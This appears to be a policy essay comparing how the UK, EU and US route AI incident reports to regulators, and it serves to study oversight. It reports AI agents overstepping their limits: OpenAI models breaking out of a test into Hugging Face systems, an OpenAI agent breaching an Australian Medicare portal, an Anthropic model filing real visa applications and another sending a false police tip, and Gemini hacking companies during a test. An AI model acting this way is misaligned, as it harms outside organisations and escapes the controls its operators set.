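US road safety is an easier test, and the sectoral regulator has done well there. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order covered crashes where the system had been running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies still had to report a crash if the software handed back control just beforehand. The agency originally required companies to report the most serious crashes within a day, and extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

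A regulator with enforcement powers can penalize a company for incomplete incident reports. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging. The company recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. An office that only collects reports to learn from them, like NASA's confidential scheme for pilots, could not have imposed that penalty.

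Incidents are easier to report for cars than for most AI products. A crash is hard to overlook, and the company reporting it has often developed the driving software itself, so it knows the version. A hospital or bank that buys a product built on someone else's model has neither advantage. Even for cars, the public data can lack detail, because companies may ask the agency to withhold the software version and the crash narrative as confidential business information.

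Finance is a more typical case. British financial firms must already tell their regulators about anything those regulators would reasonably expect to know, which would include a serious failure of an AI system. Since January 2025, the Treasury has also been able to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. These suppliers must report major incidents affecting their services to both the financial regulators and the firms they serve.

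This weakens the claim that only a central body could reach the developer of a general-purpose model, since the Treasury could in principle designate such a developer. But the regime is about stability, and a model that wrongly rejects a few hundred loan applicants doesn't threaten stability or cause an outage, so the lender might never regard it as an incident. And if the developer did report a fault, the financial regulators would learn of it before the hospital using the same model did.

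### The UK's turn in 2026

The UK government has since begun to add a central layer through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, drinking water, transport and health, with a different regulator for each sector. It would extend the rules to data centres, companies that control large electricity flows to smart appliances, and medium and large IT service providers, according to a July House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

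For cyber incidents, the bill would create something close to hybrid reporting. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that an organisation would have to notify both its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send both a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would also cover incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service.

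In February 2026 the Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer proposed an amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), that would have made organisations state in these reports whether an incident involved a kind of failure new to their sector in which machine learning played a material part. It also covered near misses, where someone had prevented the failure's effects. This version of the sectoral approach would have added only one question to a form that companies have to complete anyway. Its weakness is that it defines new failures by sector, so a failure reported as new by water companies may already be familiar to energy companies without either knowing.

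Ministers went further in October. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to use the bill to get near misses reported and lessons shared. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the resulting amendment to 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it a week later. The new clause would allow regulations to give a minister functions concerning loss-of-control incidents in regulated services. In these incidents, an AI agent acts without an attacker directing it and goes outside the limits its operator set.

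The clause grants a power to make rules that do not exist yet. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. If a power company's AI maintenance agent started changing settings it had no permission to touch, the 24-hour and 72-hour reports would be a natural way for the company to tell its energy regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, which would then inform the minister. But the regulations could instead require the company, or even the agent's developer, to report directly to the minister. The UK's choice will not be clear until ministers publish a draft.

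Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it is. On this reading, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect the developer and demand tests, with sanctions for refusal. Smith worries that this will slow British access to new models, and cites research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Those delays came before the clause, so they are weak evidence of its likely effect. Smith's reading still matters for deciding who should receive incident reports, because the minister would be able to investigate and enforce as well as collect information.

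Alongside the bill, officials are working out how the planned specialist capability should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this is needed because a major incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Narayan wants officials to be able to establish what went wrong, contain it and support the people affected. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working on the plans, which are still at an early stage.

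Responsibility for AI policy also appears to have moved within government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran it when the sectoral approach began, but Narayan made the October statement from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across departments. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance leads the wider programme and reports directly to the prime minister. Neither announcement names a single lead department. The move would make sense if the government now sees serious AI incidents as national emergencies as well as problems for individual regulators.

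The 2026 arrangement is therefore partly sectoral and partly central, depending on the task. Regulators would keep collecting reports and enforcing the rules in their own fields. The National Cyber Security Centre would see reports from all these fields, and the emergency response would be central. Under the new clause, investigation and the sharing of lessons could be either sectoral or central. The 2023 approach remains in place, since the MHRA and the financial regulators keep their own reporting systems.

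The bill is also not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that peers defeated the government twice in October, over regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers. A Lords committee has called the bill's scope limited and asked that regulators have enough resources to enforce it.

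The bill does not cover most of the public sector or ordinary businesses that provide no regulated service. The clause also concerns agents that exceed their limits, and a model that misreads dates while doing the job its operator gave it has not exceeded them. The council that wrongly stopped benefits would probably have nothing to report under the clause, and the hospital and the bank would have to rely on their existing regulators.

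## How EU and US rules divide the reports, and what the 2026 incidents showed

EU law already settles much of what the UK is still working out. Under the EU's AI Act, reports about AI products go mainly to national authorities, and reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the European Commission's AI Office. In the United States, California and New York have each chosen one state office to receive reports on a very small class of events, while federal agencies collect reports by sector. In 2026, AI agents from several developers left their test environments or broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents tested the rules before some of them had taken effect.

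### High-risk products in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending, education and policing, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. The system's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

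The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. They have 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or an infringement that harms people in several countries. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to act and must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it takes no action. Article 73 is therefore a form of hybrid reporting, with the Commission as the central body.

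The Act avoids some duplication by narrowing the duty where sectoral rules already require reports. Providers of AI in medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, and report other incidents through the medical device system. Financial firms similarly report major technology failures under a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, according to a note on the Commission's draft guidance republished by Mondaq. They must file an AI Act report only for incidents such as discriminatory loan decisions. Financial supervisors generally act as the market surveillance authority for the AI that banks use in their regulated services.

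This saves companies a second form, but the Commission sees less. Suppose the hypothetical misread dates had caused their harm in an EU country, with all the rules in force. If the hospital's tool counts as a medical device, its maker would report the second injection to the device regulator, and that report would not reach the Commission under Article 73. The bank's wrong refusals would qualify only if they breached fundamental rights, which a date error does not obviously do. A report of the stopped benefits is the most likely to reach the Commission, but it can't find a pattern in one report. The Act helps more with tracing the fault. A provider needs a written agreement with its model's supplier about what information the supplier will share, so the provider should at least know which model its product runs on.

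### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission's published template for these reports makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

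In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, added some product reports to those the AI Office receives. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the company now reports that system's serious incidents to the AI Office. This rule has exceptions for certain sectors: medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, courts and financial institutions. The AI Office now also receives reports of serious incidents involving AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

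For these systems, reports go the opposite way, from the AI Office to a national authority. The AI Office must inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If an American company with a representative in Ireland sells a recruitment tool that discriminates against applicants in Spain, the clause requires the AI Office to tell the Irish authority but not the Spanish one.

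The AI Office can also inspect these companies' premises, order access to their systems and fine them. These powers let it follow up a poor report, but they also give companies more reason to be careful about what they put in one.

### What applies in late 2026

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but hardly anyone has to report under it yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards, which left companies unsure how to comply. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply, so if an EU council used the faulty benefits software, the reporting duty might not cover it for several more years.

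Article 55, which the Omnibus did not postpone, has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Only the central part of the EU's largely sectoral design is in operation.

The Omnibus also moved machinery further into its own sector's rules. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission has to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 73, into the machinery regulation by a target date of August 2028.

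In November 2025 the Commission had also proposed a single entry point where companies could file the cyber and data incident reports that several EU laws require. The existing authorities would still have handled the reports. The entry point was part of a separate proposal on data and cyber law, and the Omnibus adopted in July does not create it.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Four kinds of event qualify:

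- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

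The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 it must also produce an anonymised summary each year. Although the law is fairly centralised, when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to warn whichever authority can act on the danger, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and an Illinois law use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's law also set up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

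| Rule | First recipient | Usual deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days | Formally since August 2026, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
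| RAISE Act | DIGIT | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, defends this light approach in *Regulating the Frontier*. It considers mandated transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with changes in AI. That is a fair reason not to prescribe how developers build models, but a weaker one for keeping the reporting duty narrow, since legislators need reports to find out which rules are out of date.

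### Federal reporting

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires an AI developer to report that one of its agents has escaped its limits. Federal reporting duties depend on the product, so reports of faulty scanners go to the medical device regulator and reports of crashes go to the road safety regulator.

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. The defence official Emil Michael is still designing the process for receiving these reports. Around the same time, NIST and two security agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents.

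These practices have a much lower threshold than the state laws. Hoefer explains that they cover any case where an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the controls its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They exclude cases where an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. They also define near misses and provide channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

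The states therefore require reports of only a narrow set of incidents, and the broader federal definition carries no legal duty to report. Three bills in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. That regulator would be an obvious recipient for incident reports, but none of the bills is law.

### The Hugging Face breach

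During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and told the AI Office. California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

California had a designated recipient and a legal duty to report, so the weak point was its reporting threshold. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. By late August it had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop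 new AI safety plans*).

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach under EU rules. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that it did, but that similar incidents in future may not be covered. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, infrastructure disruption or serious property damage. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

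The AI Office could act before that argument was settled. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, then asked them for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of their models. This is good evidence for a central recipient with its own powers, at least for incidents at AI developers, because a sectoral regulator probably would not have known what to ask.

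But a central body can still fail to receive a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes another case, the RubyGems incident, in which the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the threshold may again have been the problem.

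### Visa forms and the Medicare portal

An Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about them. The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

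The State Department was a sensible first recipient because it could find the applications and check its own systems. But it does not regulate AI and would not normally hear about the company's other incidents. In July, another Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Both models had acted on real websites during testing, but neither the State Department nor the police could have seen that pattern from its own case. Anthropic made the connection visible by publishing the episodes together. A central body could also have helped connect them if the company had sent it a copy of each notification.

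The false tip also shows why short deadlines may achieve less than they seem to. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew about the tip, and the deadlines in California and the EU generally start only once the company knows. Cutting the limit from 15 days to 72 hours would therefore have made little difference.

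Detection and notification were both slow in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare statistics portal in June, and the government learned of it in September. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. The company has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

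A duty to report within 72 hours could have saved most of that month, though not the weeks before OpenAI noticed. A named recipient in Australia would also have helped, since officials may not treat messages to a general inbox as urgent. Even if OpenAI had been required to report to California's office and the AI Office, neither would necessarily have told Australia in time.

Some incidents also involve more than one company that could report them. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A reporting rule would have to specify whether the lab, the developer or both should report. Otherwise, each may assume the other has done so.

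### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations, none about which office should receive reports. Judging by the cases above, the brief is mostly right to focus on other issues.

GovAI recommends changing the threshold for mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering evaluations would directly address the Hugging Face breach, which began in one. To help with late detection, GovAI also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data and making it easier to attribute an agent's actions to the company running it. If the Medicare portal's staff could have identified the agent as OpenAI's, they might have contacted the company in June.

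GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, plans to fix the failures, and a way to share lessons across the industry. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face breach, but it did so voluntarily, and GovAI says the investigation's limited scope left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules do not require outside investigations. A central body could commission them more easily than several sectoral regulators, because the investigations would need similar access to developers' logs and models.

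Opponents can reasonably object to the burden of reporting every near miss, particularly if a developer has to explain the same event to California, New York, Illinois, the AI Office and a federal agency. The burden is small now because, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout has clearly met the states' definition. It would grow quickly if each government lowered its threshold in its own way. A common form, or a rule letting one report satisfy several laws, would remove much of the duplication.

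The remaining recommendation is to try out "safe harbour" protection for companies that report early and candidly, to address their fear of lawsuits. The EU says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant can still use the facts in it. A safe harbour could prevent this, but one that is too broad would also shield careless companies. One compromise would be to protect the report itself but let victims prove the same facts from other evidence.

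Neither the state laws nor GovAI's proposals deal well with models that anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang note that the developer of such a model often cannot see what goes wrong with it. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released a worm like this, the organisations it infected would probably notice first. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to everyone who supplies or uses the model. A hospital or bank could report most quickly through the regulator it already reports to.
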